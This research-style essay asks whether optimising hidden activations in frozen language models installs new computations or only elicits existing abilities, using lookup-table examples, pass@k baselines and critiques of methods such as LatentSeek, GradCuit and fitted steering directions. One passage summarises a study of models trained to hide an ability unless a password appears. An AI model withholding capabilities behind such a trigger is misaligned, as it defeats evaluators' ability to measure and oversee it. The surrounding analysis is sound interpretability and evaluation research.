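# Can optimising a hidden activation give a language model a new computation?

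## Hidden-state interventions and what would count as a new computation

A latent intervention changes a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, without changing its weights. Researchers have worked with such interventions since at least 2020, mostly to shift the topic or tone of a model's text. They can derive the change from the model's responses to a few prompts or search for it with gradient descent, the procedure also used to train the weights. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the numbers a little in the direction that reduces the error.

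It is an open question whether optimising a hidden activation can make a frozen model (one whose weights stay fixed) perform a computation it could not perform before, perhaps one with several steps. The change might only trigger a computation that the weights already supported. Either could turn a wrong answer into a right one, so a corrected answer alone does not show which happened.

### Inside one forward pass

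A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the model's layers. To write a sentence, the program runs one forward pass per token. After each pass, it uses the probabilities to pick the next token and appends that token to the input.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how transformers, the models discussed here, process text. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information between token positions, and the MLP, a small neural network, transforms the vector at each position. Each part adds its result to the vector it read instead of overwriting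 it. Every position therefore holds a running sum, called the residual stream, of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, the model uses a final matrix to convert the stream into probabilities for the next token.

The residual stream is hundreds of numbers wide in small models and can be tens of thousands wide in large ones. Elhage and colleagues compare it to a communication channel because it does no processing itself. Whatever a layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it.

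Interventions work because an experimenter can add a vector to the residual stream just as a layer would, and the later layers take it as input along with the rest. The addition itself computes nothing. The frozen weights of the later layers do all the processing that follows, so only six layers can process a vector added at layer 90 of 96.

### Adding a vector

The basic intervention fits in one line:

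h′ = h + v

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position, v is a vector of the same width, and the forward pass continues from h′ instead of h.

*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) described Activation Addition, a way to get v that takes very little compute. To steer towards love, for example, the method runs the model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", records the stream at the same layer both times, subtracts the second recording from the first, and multiplies the difference by a strength coefficient. It then adds the result to the stream while the model processes a user's prompt. With this vector added, a sentence that began with hatred continued as a declaration of love. In GPT-2-XL, whose stream is 1,600 numbers wide, adding a wedding vector at the best layer produced wedding words in more than 90% of completions,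 compared with about 2% without it.

The team withdrew its claim to state-of-the-art results in a later revision, *Steering Language Models Without Optimisation*. On one test of toxic text, its method improved on the unsteered model by 20%, while the best rival method improved on it by 29%. In both versions, the team says it did not examine effects on reasoning and doubts that activation engineering can teach a model a new skill. That doubt is an opinion, since the team did not try to teach a new skill in any of its experiments.

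A contrast vector is the difference between two states that the model already produces. Gradient descent isn't limited to such differences, so it can find a point in the stream that no prompt would reach. This is the main reason to think that optimisation might do more than Activation Addition did. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) gives a simple example, which freezes the model M and chooses the single vector v that minimises the sum of L(M(hᵢ + v), aᵢ) over the training questions, where aᵢ is a correct final answer to question i and the loss L falls as the model gives that answer more probability. Training scores only the answer tokens, which follow text that the model has already written, so the vector still needs to be tested on newly generated responses. *SALSA* (2026) also trains vectors on a frozen model, for speech recognition.

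How many inputs share a vector matters as much as how the experimenter found it. *Nudging Hidden States* (2026), which studies models that process audio, uses both a vector computed separately for each question, which requires extra forward passes, and a vector averaged over a dataset and reused for every question. Neither is optimised. Strictly speaking, a steering vector is the same for every input. Fitting a separate change to each question is per-input optimisation, and if the experimenter fits that change to the question's known answer, the answer can simply leak into v.

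An intermediate case is a small trained network that uses the input to compute the change to the hidden state. *COLD-Steer* (2026) contrasts earlier methods of this kind with those that train one constant vector. Because the network has its own weights, it may do part of the computation itself, so its success is weaker evidence of what the frozen model can do.

### Two lookup tables

Four different claims can hide behind the sentence "the vector made the model solve it". A small task from Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, keeps them apart. A lookup table assigns to each string of three bits another such string, arbitrarily, with no two inputs sharing an output. Since the entries follow no rule, a model can only learn them by heart. The output of one table is always a valid input to the next, so tables can follow one another without limit. These are three of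 the eight rows for a table g followed by a table c:

| Input | After g | After g, then c |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 010 | 101 |
| 001 | 110 | 111 |
| 010 | 001 | 000 |

Suppose a frozen model has learned g and c and answers correctly for each alone. It mostly fails when asked to apply g and then c in a single forward pass, without writing down the middle value. An experimenter now adds a vector, and the model answers 101 for the input 000.

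The vector may force the output just by raising the probability of "101", without the model using either table. In that case, the model would still produce "101" when given 010, where the right answer is 000.

**The vector made an existing behaviour more likely.** Perhaps the model could already chain the two tables unreliably, or reliably when the prompt included worked examples. The vector then raises accuracy on all inputs, which is useful, but it elicits an ability that was in the weights before, as a better prompt would.

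**The vector wrote a state.** Suppose the model does chain the tables on some question, and holds 010, the value of g(000), in its residual stream before it answers. If later layers apply c to whatever value is there, replacing 010 with 001 changes the answer from 101 to 000, and replacing it with 110 changes the answer to 111. In both cases the experimenter supplies the intermediate value instead of g, and the frozen weights still compute c. The evidence for a state write is that the answer changes as c predicts for each replacement, and collecting this evidence requires separate methods.

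**The vector installed a computation** if one fixed v, fitted on some inputs and some pairs of tables, lets the frozen model look up an input in the first table, look up the result in the second and answer correctly for inputs and pairs not used in the fitting. The fitting could not have stored those answers in v, because it had no access to them.

On a task this small, memorisation can easily look like installation. Applying two tables in succession is equivalent to applying a third, one of the 8! = 40,320 one-to-one tables on three-bit strings. Specifying that table takes a little over 15 bits, which a vector of 1,600 numbers can easily hold. A vector fitted to all eight inputs of one pair of tables may therefore have added a memorised third table, and accuracy alone would not reveal this. Holding out inputs only partly solves the problem. Liška and colleagues withheld two of the eight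 inputs for each pair, but no two inputs share an output, so the six known answers leave only two outputs for the withheld inputs, and a random assignment of those outputs would get both right half the time.

Withholding whole pairs of tables from training is a stricter test than withholding single inputs. *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks* (2019) used eight tables, which form 64 ordered pairs. It withheld single inputs, eight complete pairs, and every pair that included either of two chosen tables. A vector that supposedly installs "apply one table, then the other" should be tested on withheld pairs like these.

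A model that has learned the individual tables doesn't automatically learn to chain them. Liška and colleagues trained 50,000 recurrent networks (an older design than the transformer), most of which mastered all the single tables and then the pairs on the inputs they had seen. Only about 2% of the networks exceeded 80% accuracy on withheld inputs. In *The Neural Data Router* (2021), standard transformers trained on chained lookups also failed to generalise, with the tables listed in either order. These networks were all trained on the task from scratch, and a large pretrained model may well do better. Still, a model can have g and c but lack the step from one to the other, so it is reasonable to try to install that step.

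### When the unmodified model has really failed

Testing on unseen inputs guards against memorised answers but not against elicitation, because an ability the model already had would also work on unseen inputs. To guard against elicitation, the experimenter has to show that the unmodified model fails even after a serious effort to make it succeed.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent ability and an absent one can give identical performance before any training. A poor score on a bare question is therefore weak evidence that the ability is absent. A test should at least include a clear instruction, several phrasings and a good number of worked examples, though even this can miss a latent ability. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, trained models to hide a known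 ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to elicit it without the password. According to the team's summary, further training of the weights was most effective, worked examples were moderately effective, and activation steering was not effective.

The small size of an intervention also doesn't show whether it added a new computation or elicited an existing ability. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits of information, in many cases from a single example, can unlock a large part of a model's best performance when the ability is latent. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of a performance gap. Both results concern changes to weights, so they apply to added vectors only by analogy. Still, they suggest that elicitation alone could explain a jump in accuracy from adding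 a vector of 1,600 trained numbers.

The remaining check is to sample many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is right. If each sample independently has probability p of being right, pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which rises quickly with k. A model that is right one time in twenty has about a 96% chance of producing at least one right answer in 64 samples. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning, which trains the weights by rewarding correct answers, adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but with k in the tens or hundreds, the same models before this training matched and then surpassed them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics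 problems that one model seemed to have learned to solve through reinforcement learning, and the model before this training solved every one of them within 64 attempts.

However, training can yield solutions that heavy sampling does not find, at least when it may change the weights. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of problems on which a model scored 0% even at pass@128, and 100% after reinforcement learning in stages. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) cautions that pass@k varies with the sampling settings and does not exhaustively measure what a model can reach.

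Guessing is a worse problem for the two tables than for mathematics. There are only eight possible answers, so a model that guessed at random would have a pass@64 of 99.98%. Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind a subset of the correct answers, and on the hardest school mathematics problems most of those answers had sound reasoning. This check is impossible when a model answers in a single pass, because it writes no reasoning. Longer strings would make lucky guesses rarer. With ten bits there are 1,024 possible answers, and 64 random guesses include the correct one about 6% of the time. Reading the probability of the correct answer directly from the forward pass and comparing it with chance would also help, and would make sampling unnecessary.

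Whether the unmodified model may write intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before answering depends on the claim being tested. If it writes 010 first, it can apply c in a later forward pass and might then solve the task without the vector. A claim that the model gained an ability it lacked altogether must therefore be tested against an unmodified model that can write any amount before answering. A claim about single-pass reasoning, where the model reaches the answer without writing any steps, is narrower, so neither model should write anything before the answer.

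### Whether a new combination counts

Suppose the vector passes all of these tests and the model now chains g and c. A sceptic can still say that nothing new has appeared, because both lookups were in the weights from the start.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, take the opposite view. They define a skill as the ability to infer the output of a string function f from its input x. After their models had learned some functions, reinforcement learning taught them to compute unseen compositions g(f(x)), and this ability carried over to chains of more than two functions. Yuan and colleagues call this a genuinely new skill and point out that people also acquire skills by combining old ones.

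The best support for that view comes from models that have the component skills but fail to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, yet almost always failed when a problem needed both. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning lengthened the chains a model could handle only if its earlier training had included some two-part chains. Without them it brought no improvement, even though the model had every sub-skill. This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' finding on whether training can produce composition in a model that had none. In both findings, though, composition is something a model can lack even when it has all the component skills.

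The sceptic also has a good case, as an experiment with trained input vectors illustrates. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) taught a small model seven operations on digits, froze it, and then trained 20 vectors for each of two "new" operations. These vectors go in the input where word embeddings would be. One of the new operations turns odd digits into 0 and even digits into 1. The model already had an operation that adds 1 to every digit and another that turns odd digits into 1 and even digits into 0. Applying these in sequence turns 472 into 583 and then 101, the same result as the new operation (provided that 9 wraps round to 0). Accuracy alone cannot show whether the frozen model combines the operations in this way. The paper cites earlier work for the claim that such tuning succeeds only if the weights already contain the necessary circuits.

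Applied strictly, however, the sceptic's standard would settle the question by definition. Every operation after the edit uses the model's existing weights, so if only new circuits counted as new computations, no vector could install one. It would be no better to go to the opposite extreme and count as new any task that nobody had thought to try.

Installation therefore means giving a frozen model a computation that works on unseen inputs and that it could not perform before. A new combination of old circuits qualifies. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) similarly counts a test case as new if its particular combination of components was absent from training, even if every component was there. That is not quite enough for a frozen model, because a combination it was never trained on may work anyway. "Could not perform" has to mean that the unmodified model failed at the combination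 under good prompts, with worked examples and over many samples. If it succeeded under any of these conditions, the vector's effect is elicitation, however large the gain. The classification depends on how thoroughly the unmodified model was tested, so a better prompt found later could show that a supposed installation was elicitation.

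## Optimising a hidden state for one input

Fitting a separate activation change to each question gives gradient descent the most freedom, because each change only has to work for one question. Correct answers are therefore easy to obtain, but they are also hard to interpret.

### The search, step by step

In the earlier example with two lookup tables, applying g and then c to 000 gives 101, but the frozen model gets this wrong.

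The experimenter first chooses a token position and a layer at which to intervene. The prompt's last token position is a natural choice, since the model produces the first token of its answer from there. The layer determines how much of the model's computation the change can affect.

The search also needs a starting value and a loss. With v = 0, it starts from the model's normal behaviour. If the experimenter knows the correct answer, the obvious loss is

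L(v) = −log p(101 | question, v)

which falls as the model gives 101 more probability. For an answer of several tokens, the loss adds up one such term per token, and the model predicts each token with the correct earlier ones already in place.

One forward pass yields the loss. Backpropagation then works backwards through the layers and calculates, for every number in v, how much the loss would change if that number rose slightly. The calculation uses the weights of every layer between v and the output, but the experimenter updates only v:

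v ← v − η∇L(v)

Here the gradient ∇L(v) is the list of those sensitivities, and η is the step size. The cycle repeats until the model gives the wanted output or the budget runs out.

Without a limit on its length, v can grow until it overwhelms the original state and the generated text becomes incoherent. The experimenter can cap v's length after each step, add a penalty such as λ‖v‖² to the loss, or rotate the state so that only its direction changes. These limits don't prevent the vector from encoding an answer, because a short vector in a suitable direction may be enough.

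Finally, the model generates text with the change in place. The number of tokens matters a lot because each one requires another forward pass.

The gradient has a simple form if the experimenter edits the state just before the final matrix (and ignores the normalisation step there). Let w_k be the row of that matrix for token k, and p_k the probability of that token. The direction that raises the log-probability of the correct token y fastest is

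w_y − Σ p_k w_k

A step in this direction moves the state towards the row for 101 and away from the average row of the tokens the model currently predicts. This writes the answer into the state without any lookup. At an earlier layer, the search could instead find a state that triggers the two lookups, but the loss would be just as low either way, so the procedure doesn't favour that solution over writing in the answer directly.

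### How much one vector can hold

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) ran this kind of search with whole sentences as targets in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They froze GPT-2 and, for each sentence, fitted a vector that made the model generate that sentence when added to its hidden states. The copies were nearly perfect, scoring above 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. This did not require a new ability, because GPT-2 could already produce English and the vector determined which sentence it produced.

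Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) took the same idea much further in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They trained one vector per text, placed in the input where a word embedding would normally go, until the frozen model could regenerate the text. The vector is therefore a soft prompt of length one rather than an edit to a middle layer. Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B recovered 1,568 tokens, or several pages, from a single vector. The limit depended less on a text's length than on how well the model could predict it, since the weights can fill in whatever is predictable.

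A fitted vector has room for a three-bit answer such as 101, and even for a worked solution of 200 tokens, so its capacity can't rule out that it simply contains the answer. If the loss targets a particular written solution, the vector may make the model recite that solution, and a reader could mistake the sound reasoning in the text for reasoning the model carried out.

### Who did the two lookups

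If the loss contains the correct answer, somebody already applied g and c to get that answer before the search began. The fitted vector may only pass on the answer, in which case it would fail on any other input.

Withholding the answer helps only to a limited extent, because the search can still find it using a checker that only accepts or rejects each output. The task has eight possible outputs, and the search can push the model off each rejected output until the checker accepts 101. The model then produces 101 in a single forward pass, but the checker had to chain the two lookups to recognise it as correct, and the trial and error took place in the search loop outside the model.

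The amount of work in such a loop is easy to underestimate. K updates require K forward passes and K backward passes, one after another. In a model with M layers, that is about 2KM layer operations in sequence, compared with M for one ordinary pass. Ten updates to a 32-layer model come to 640 operations, against 32. If the model also writes a full response in every round, as it does in the methods below, the total is far larger. The last forward pass looks like single-pass reasoning only if one leaves out everything that produced v. (How many steps a single pass can carry out by itself is a separate question about serial depth.)

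Installation requires a computation that works on unseen inputs. A vector fitted to one question can't meet that definition, because the next question needs a new search. The complete procedure may well generalise, but it includes an optimiser and a source of feedback as well as the frozen model. A success shows that there is some hidden state from which the remaining layers produce the desired output. Fitting one vector to many questions at once is a harder test.

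### Feedback from the answer, a classifier or the model

Published methods differ most in where their feedback comes from. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) use the correct answer, though they search by trial rather than gradient descent. They first let the model write a chain of thought and record its hidden state at every token. Then they run the same question with an instruction to answer directly, replace the state at the last prompt position with one recorded state, and check the resulting answer against the answer key. Repeating this for every recorded state takes about 185 runs per question for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 238 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

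This activation patching sorts the states into those that led to the right answer and those that did not. With c⁺ and c⁻ as the averages of the two groups, the direction for the question is

d = c⁺ − 0.5c⁻

Before the model answers, Mehrafarin and Konstas rotate its state at the last prompt position to point along d, keeping its length. They do this once, at layer 29 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 25 of 28 in Qwen. Each direction depends on a couple of hundred comparisons with the answer key for the same question the model then answers.

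A classifier supplies weaker feedback that says nothing about which answer is right. Wang, Ma and Xu (2026), in *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization*, work with base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training to follow instructions. They trained a small network to tell hidden states of step-by-step responses from those of responses that simply state an answer. When the classifier judges a state to be of the second kind, the method changes it by up to 200 gradient steps to increase

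log f(h) − λ‖h − h₀‖²

where f(h) is the classifier's probability that the state belongs to step-by-step text and h₀ is the original state. The second term keeps h close to h₀. The method also adds random noise at each step, and repeats the check for every token the model generates. Since f measures a style of writing, this loss gives the search no direct way to put the answer in the vector.

The third source is the model's own evaluation. *Seek in the Dark* (Li, Li et al., 2025) introduced LatentSeek, in which the model writes an ordinary chain of thought and then scores its own response between −1 and 0. The method takes the last layer's output vectors for the first part of that response, perhaps the first 20% of its tokens, and uses the score to adjust them. It converts each adjusted vector back into a token, lets the model continue from those tokens, and scores the new response. It repeats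 this until the score is high enough or it has made about ten updates.

The final matrix converts the adjusted vectors to tokens, and the model's layers process only those tokens, never the vectors themselves. An unmodified model given the same opening tokens would continue in the same way. LatentSeek is therefore in effect a search for a better opening to the response, and the unmodified model could produce any response it finds.

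Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GradCuit*, move the change into the middle of the network, where half the layers still have to process it. They add the sentence "Let's think about this problem and solve it step by step." after the prompt, and optimise the hidden states of its tokens at the middle layer. After each response, the model judges its own final answer, and the reward R is 0 if it accepts the answer and −1 if it rejects it. The loss is

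L = −R Σ log p(xₜ)

summed over the tokens xₜ of the response just written. An accepted answer ends the search. For a rejected one, the loss becomes Σ log p(xₜ), and reducing it makes the rejected response less likely. The gradient therefore contains no information about the right answer, or even about which step went wrong, because it pushes against the sound steps of a rejected response along with the faulty one. Then the model writes a new response, always choosing the most probable next token, and judges it again. The method allows at most ten updates and sets no limit on the size of the change.

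Answer storage is a minor concern for the last three methods. Their similarity to ordinary resampling is more serious, because LatentSeek and GradCuit both produce several responses and keep one that passes the model's evaluation.

### Comparison with resampling and random changes

Li and colleagues compared LatentSeek with best-of-N, which samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. They used about as many samples as LatentSeek made updates. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the average accuracy over five models was 73.4% for a single chain of thought, 80.5% for best-of-N and 83.3% for LatentSeek. On MATH-500, a set of 500 harder mathematics problems, the averages were 60.8%, 61.2% and 64.6%. Resampling alone therefore achieved most of the gain on GSM8K, but LatentSeek scored about three points higher than best-of-N on both sets.

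Later runs by other groups make even those three points uncertain. Egbuna, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized Latent Steering*, tested LatentSeek as a rival to their own method, and Yu and colleagues did the same. The three sets of results for LLaMA 3.1 8B on GSM8K, all with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning in ordinary text, look like this:

| Who ran the test | Chain of thought | LatentSeek |
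|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 50.2% | 78.5% |
| Egbuna and colleagues | 54.0% | 54.1% |
| Yu and colleagues | 81.7% | 82.6% |

Before any intervention, the same model's scores on the same problems ranged from 50% to 82%. The spread probably reflects prompts, answer formats and rules for extracting answers more than the model's arithmetic. LatentSeek's 28-point gain appears only in the run with the lowest starting score.

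The results with JSON, a machine-readable format, support the same conclusion. When Egbuna and colleagues asked Qwen 2.5 7B for JSON on MATH-500, its accuracy was 3.5%, compared with 76.0% in free text. LatentSeek raised the JSON score to 56.0% but barely changed the free-text score, which was 75.4%. The model evidently could solve most of these problems but failed to give the answers in the required format. One of the largest gains that Li and colleagues report follows the same pattern. Optimisation raised the GSM8K score of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights from 15.3% to 44.2% with a JSON prompt, but the model had scored 68.1% with the other prompt and no optimisation.

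Li and colleagues also replaced the model's verdict with a perfect verifier that knows the correct answer, and the average gain over chain of thought rose to 19.1 points. This figure resembles pass@k more than accuracy, because the search stops as soon as it finds the right answer. The relevant comparison would be the unmodified model's pass@k for the same number of attempts.

GradCuit has the more informative controls. It averaged 64.5% over 30 combinations of model, benchmark and answer format, compared with 57.9% for chain of thought. The next best method was self-consistency, a majority vote over five sampled responses, at 62.1%. GradCuit generated only 2.42 responses per question on average, so the number of responses doesn't explain its advantage.

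Counting responses somewhat favours GradCuit, because the count leaves out the backward passes and the model's verdicts, which can each be up to 8,192 tokens long. GradCuit can also make eleven attempts on a hard question, while the other methods stop at five, and their prompts lacked the extra sentence about solving the problem step by step. A closer baseline would sample from the prompt with that sentence until the same verifier accepts a response, up to eleven times.

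Yu and colleagues did run something close to this. In one variant they kept the sentence, the verifier and the stopping rule but replaced the gradient with a random direction at each step. The averages below cover 15 settings in which the model had to put its final answer in a box:

| Version | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 60.5% |
| Added sentence, no change to hidden states | 62.0% |
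| Added sentence, random changes | 64.2% |
| Added sentence, gradient changes (GradCuit) | 66.6% |

GradCuit gained 6.1 points over chain of thought. The sentence accounts for 1.5 of these, retrying with random changes for another 2.2, and the gradient for the remaining 2.4. A random direction carries no information about the problem, so it presumably helps in the same way as resampling. It changes which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, the response then continues differently, and the verifier gets another answer to judge.

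The gradient version beat the random one in 14 of the 15 settings and tied in the other, so the difference is probably real, though each setting had only one run. It is less clear whether the difference comes from the direction of the change, because the step sizes did not match. Each random step had a total length of 0.001, whereas Adam, the optimiser used for the gradient steps, initially moves every number by about 0.001. In the smallest of the five models, whose stream is 3,072 numbers wide, the first gradient step is therefore nearly 200 times as long as a random one. Random steps of equal length might have closed the gap or ruined the text.

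The largest gains came from the rotated states, but there is no comparison of either kind for them. Across 25 tasks, the directions that Mehrafarin and Konstas built raised the accuracy of direct answers from 46% to 85% for LLaMA and from 52% to 86% for Qwen. Full chains of thought reached 69% and 77%, respectively. On questions that the model got wrong both directly and with a chain of thought, the directions produced the right answer 64% of the time for LLaMA and 70% for Qwen.

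Each of these directions is based on a couple of hundred scored attempts. At least one patched run gave the right answer on 96% of the questions for LLaMA and 98% for Qwen, so using the answer key to pick a successful run would have scored higher than the rotation. The natural baseline would be pass@185 for ordinary sampling, which on tasks with only two possible answers would be close to 100% for any model that varies its answers at all. Mehrafarin and Konstas include a control built from the failed states, which lowered accuracy to 9% and 16%. But they also used the answer key to select those states, so the control can't isolate how much of the effect comes from using the key.

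On a task that asks for the truth value of a logical expression, the directions raised LLaMA's accuracy from 58% to 100% while it wrote about three tokens per question. That is too few for written steps, and at most three layers come after the rotation, so the answer was most likely already present in the direction. The direction points towards the states that had led the model to output the correct one of two words and away from those that had not.

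### How much comes from writing more

In the same study, the results were different on tasks that require calculation. On GSM8K, LLaMA wrote about 39 tokens with the rotation, compared with one for a direct answer and 179 for a chain of thought, and its accuracy rose from 9% to 86%. The 39 tokens were short calculations such as "$21 + $50 = $71". On a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, it wrote 55 tokens and its accuracy rose from nearly zero to 82%. So on arithmetic, the rotated state undid the instruction to answer without steps, and the model wrote out its working. A prompt that asks for brief working might have much of the same effect, but Mehrafarin and Konstas did not try one.

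The classifier method is meant solely to make the model write out steps. It raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 11.3% to 18.2%, and the average response grew from 16 to 68 tokens. Wang and colleagues also report results for two simpler edits to the hidden state. One gave 15.9% accuracy with responses of 32 tokens, and the other gave 15.7% with 43 tokens. Longer responses broadly went with higher accuracy, though four points are too few to prove a relation. In one example, the unmodified model gives the cost of some gift bags as $12. After the optimisation, it writes out the number of bags (12) and their total price ($24), which is correct.

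The same model could already write such solutions. To train the classifier, Wang and colleagues collected step-by-step responses from Mistral-7B itself by starting from different first tokens and letting the model continue. They describe their method as unlocking abilities and write that it cannot "inject new capabilities". Their tests used a bare question-and-answer template and compared the method with greedy generation (always taking the most probable token) and with other edits to hidden states. They did not compare it with resampling, with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, or with the random noise alone. Adding a single sentence to the prompt may well have matched the result.

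Response length is a less obvious explanation for the results of GradCuit and LatentSeek, because both start from models that already reason step by step. It could still explain GradCuit's results, since Yu and colleagues report the number of responses but not their length. In their measurements, the response tokens most sensitive to changes in the optimised states were connecting words such as "because" and "therefore", which suggests that these states act on the written reasoning.

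Optimising a hidden state can also raise accuracy while shortening the text. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (Hou, Li and You, 2026) studies models that tend to reason at excessive length. The method defines a region of hidden states typical of concise solutions. Whenever the state at the end of a reasoning step falls outside that region, the method moves it to the nearest point inside. Accuracy rose by as much as 12.1%, while the models wrote 11.8% to 52.8% fewer tokens. Repetition and needless checking had been causing these models to get answers wrong, so the optimisation raised accuracy by reducing both.

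In all of this work, the models are allowed to write before they answer, and they do so on problems that need calculation. None of the experiments tests whether an optimised state can make a model chain several steps in a single pass. The closest is the one in which models answer logical expressions in three tokens, but it uses directions built with the correct answers.

### Replacing the search with one fixed vector

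Egbuna and colleagues aimed to show that a vector computed once and reused need not do worse than a separate search for each question. If the separate searches add something that a shared vector can't, the reused vector should do worse. Their method, Amortized Latent Steering, collects hidden states from correct and incorrect responses to 1,500 training problems, averages each group, and subtracts one average from the other to get an ordinary steering vector. While the model answers a new question, the method compares each hidden state with this vector and adds α times the vector if their directions differ enough, which happens at about 30% of tokens.

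With free-text prompts on GSM8K, Qwen scored 90.6% with the fixed vector, 90.4% with LatentSeek and 91.0% with plain chain of thought. For LLaMA, the figures were 51.4%, 54.1% and 54.0%. The fixed vector roughly matches LatentSeek here because neither noticeably improves on the unmodified model. With JSON prompts there was more room to improve, and LatentSeek raised accuracy more than the fixed vector did. It reached 85.8% with Qwen and 83.6% with LLaMA, compared with 70.4% and 68.8% for the fixed vector.

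The headline result of Egbuna and colleagues is that adding a fixed vector raises Qwen's score on MATH-500 from 76.0% to 91.0%. But their table of different strengths also gives 91.0% at α = 0, when the method adds nothing, so the vector can't be responsible for that score. For GSM8K, the table gives 76.0% at α = 0. The chain-of-thought scores are the other way round, with 76.0% on MATH-500 and 91.0% on GSM8K. The response times for the 91.0% entries also look more like those for GSM8K, so some rows may be labelled with the wrong benchmark.

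The comparison with resampling doesn't help much either. In seven of eight cases, a vote over five samples scored exactly the same as one greedy response, so the samples may hardly have differed.

Wang and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because all their methods edit the same layers of the same models. On GSM8K, optimising each state beat the best of the simpler precomputed edits by 1.4 points for Mistral-7B and 2.0 for Gemma-7B. For the two smaller models the difference was about a tenth of a point, and one of them did better with the simpler edit. Every control vector had the same strength in that comparison, but when they varied the strength of one, it still scored below the optimised states. For making a model write out its steps, most of the benefit therefore seems to come from an edit that many questions can share, and optimising for each question adds a little.

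The rotated states show the opposite pattern. Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions of all the questions in a task and applied the result to those same questions. Accuracy fell back to 46% for LLaMA and 50% for Qwen, which is the same as answering directly or slightly worse. Only GSM8K and the multi-step arithmetic task kept a gain of more than ten points, which would fit with averaging preserving a general push towards written working and cancelling whatever is specific to one question. They also trained a model to predict each direction from the prompt alone, and that brought no gain either. The useful part of those directions was specific to each question, and it came from a chain of thought that the model had already written and that had already been checked against an answer key.

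## Training one vector for a whole task

A vector fitted to one question can carry that question's answer, but a vector shared by thousands of questions can't carry all their answers, because pushing the model towards 12 on one problem pushes it away from 7 on the next. The experimenter can also test a shared vector on questions that weren't used to fit it. A shared vector is therefore a better candidate for installing a new computation than any vector optimised for a single input.

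The strongest results come from mathematics, where training a small set of vectors raised several frozen models to about the same accuracy as training all their weights. How much this proves depends on what the models could already do, which their official starting scores measure poorly.

### From one question to many

If the training questions come with answers, the experimenter adds up the loss over all of them:

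L(v) = −Σ log p(aᵢ | qᵢ, v)

The gradient is then the sum of the gradients for each question. Components that point in opposite directions for different questions cancel, leaving a change that helps many questions at once.

In the example with two lookup tables, this cancellation can be complete. Suppose the model cannot chain g and c, gives each of the eight possible outputs a probability of 1/8, and writes each output as a single token. If the vector acts just before the final matrix, the gradient for one input is the matrix row of the correct output minus the average of all eight rows. Each output is correct for exactly one input, so the eight gradients add up to zero. The loss is also convex in the vector at this point, so no larger change would help either. This calculation leaves out the normalisation step before the final matrix. A useful shared vector has to act earlier, where the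 remaining layers can respond to it differently for different inputs.

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to check final answers. The model writes N responses to a question, and each response yᵢ gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The method subtracts the average reward b from each reward and changes v in the direction

Σ (rᵢ − b) ∇ log p(yᵢ | q, v)

If one response in four is correct, b is 0.25. The correct response gets a weight of 0.75 and the other three get −0.25 each, so the update makes the correct one more likely and the others less likely. If all four are wrong, every weight is zero and the question doesn't change the vector. Training can therefore only start from questions the model already sometimes answers correctly.

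### An early vector trained without answers

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, did without answers altogether. They add a vector to the residual stream at an early layer and search for the one that most changes the activations at a later layer. For a single prompt, the search maximises

Σ ‖zₜ(v) − zₜ(0)‖ᵖ, with ‖v‖ = R

where zₜ(v) is the later layer's state at token position t with the vector in place, and zₜ(0) is the same state without it. R fixes the length of the vector, and a larger p concentrates the change on a few token positions. Nothing in this objective refers to a task or a correct answer. It finds directions to which the layers in between already respond strongly.

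In one experiment, Mack and Turner tested Qwen-1.8B, a small base model, on questions such as "a=5+6, b=2+7. What is a*b?" The prompt began with a similar question followed by only its answer, which primed the model to reply with just a number. The model was right 11% of the time. They trained 32 vectors on one such prompt, and seven of them made the model write out its working. One of the seven raised accuracy to 63% on versions of the question with other numbers.

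On the training prompt, the model with this vector first gave 80, the answer to the example question. It then worked through the problem step by step and reached 99, the correct answer. The vector had generalised from one unlabelled prompt, which was a striking result in 2024. It is still a clear case of elicitation, because the prompt had discouraged written working and the vector restored it. A fair baseline would use a prompt whose example shows the working, but the 11% comes from a prompt whose example leaves it out.

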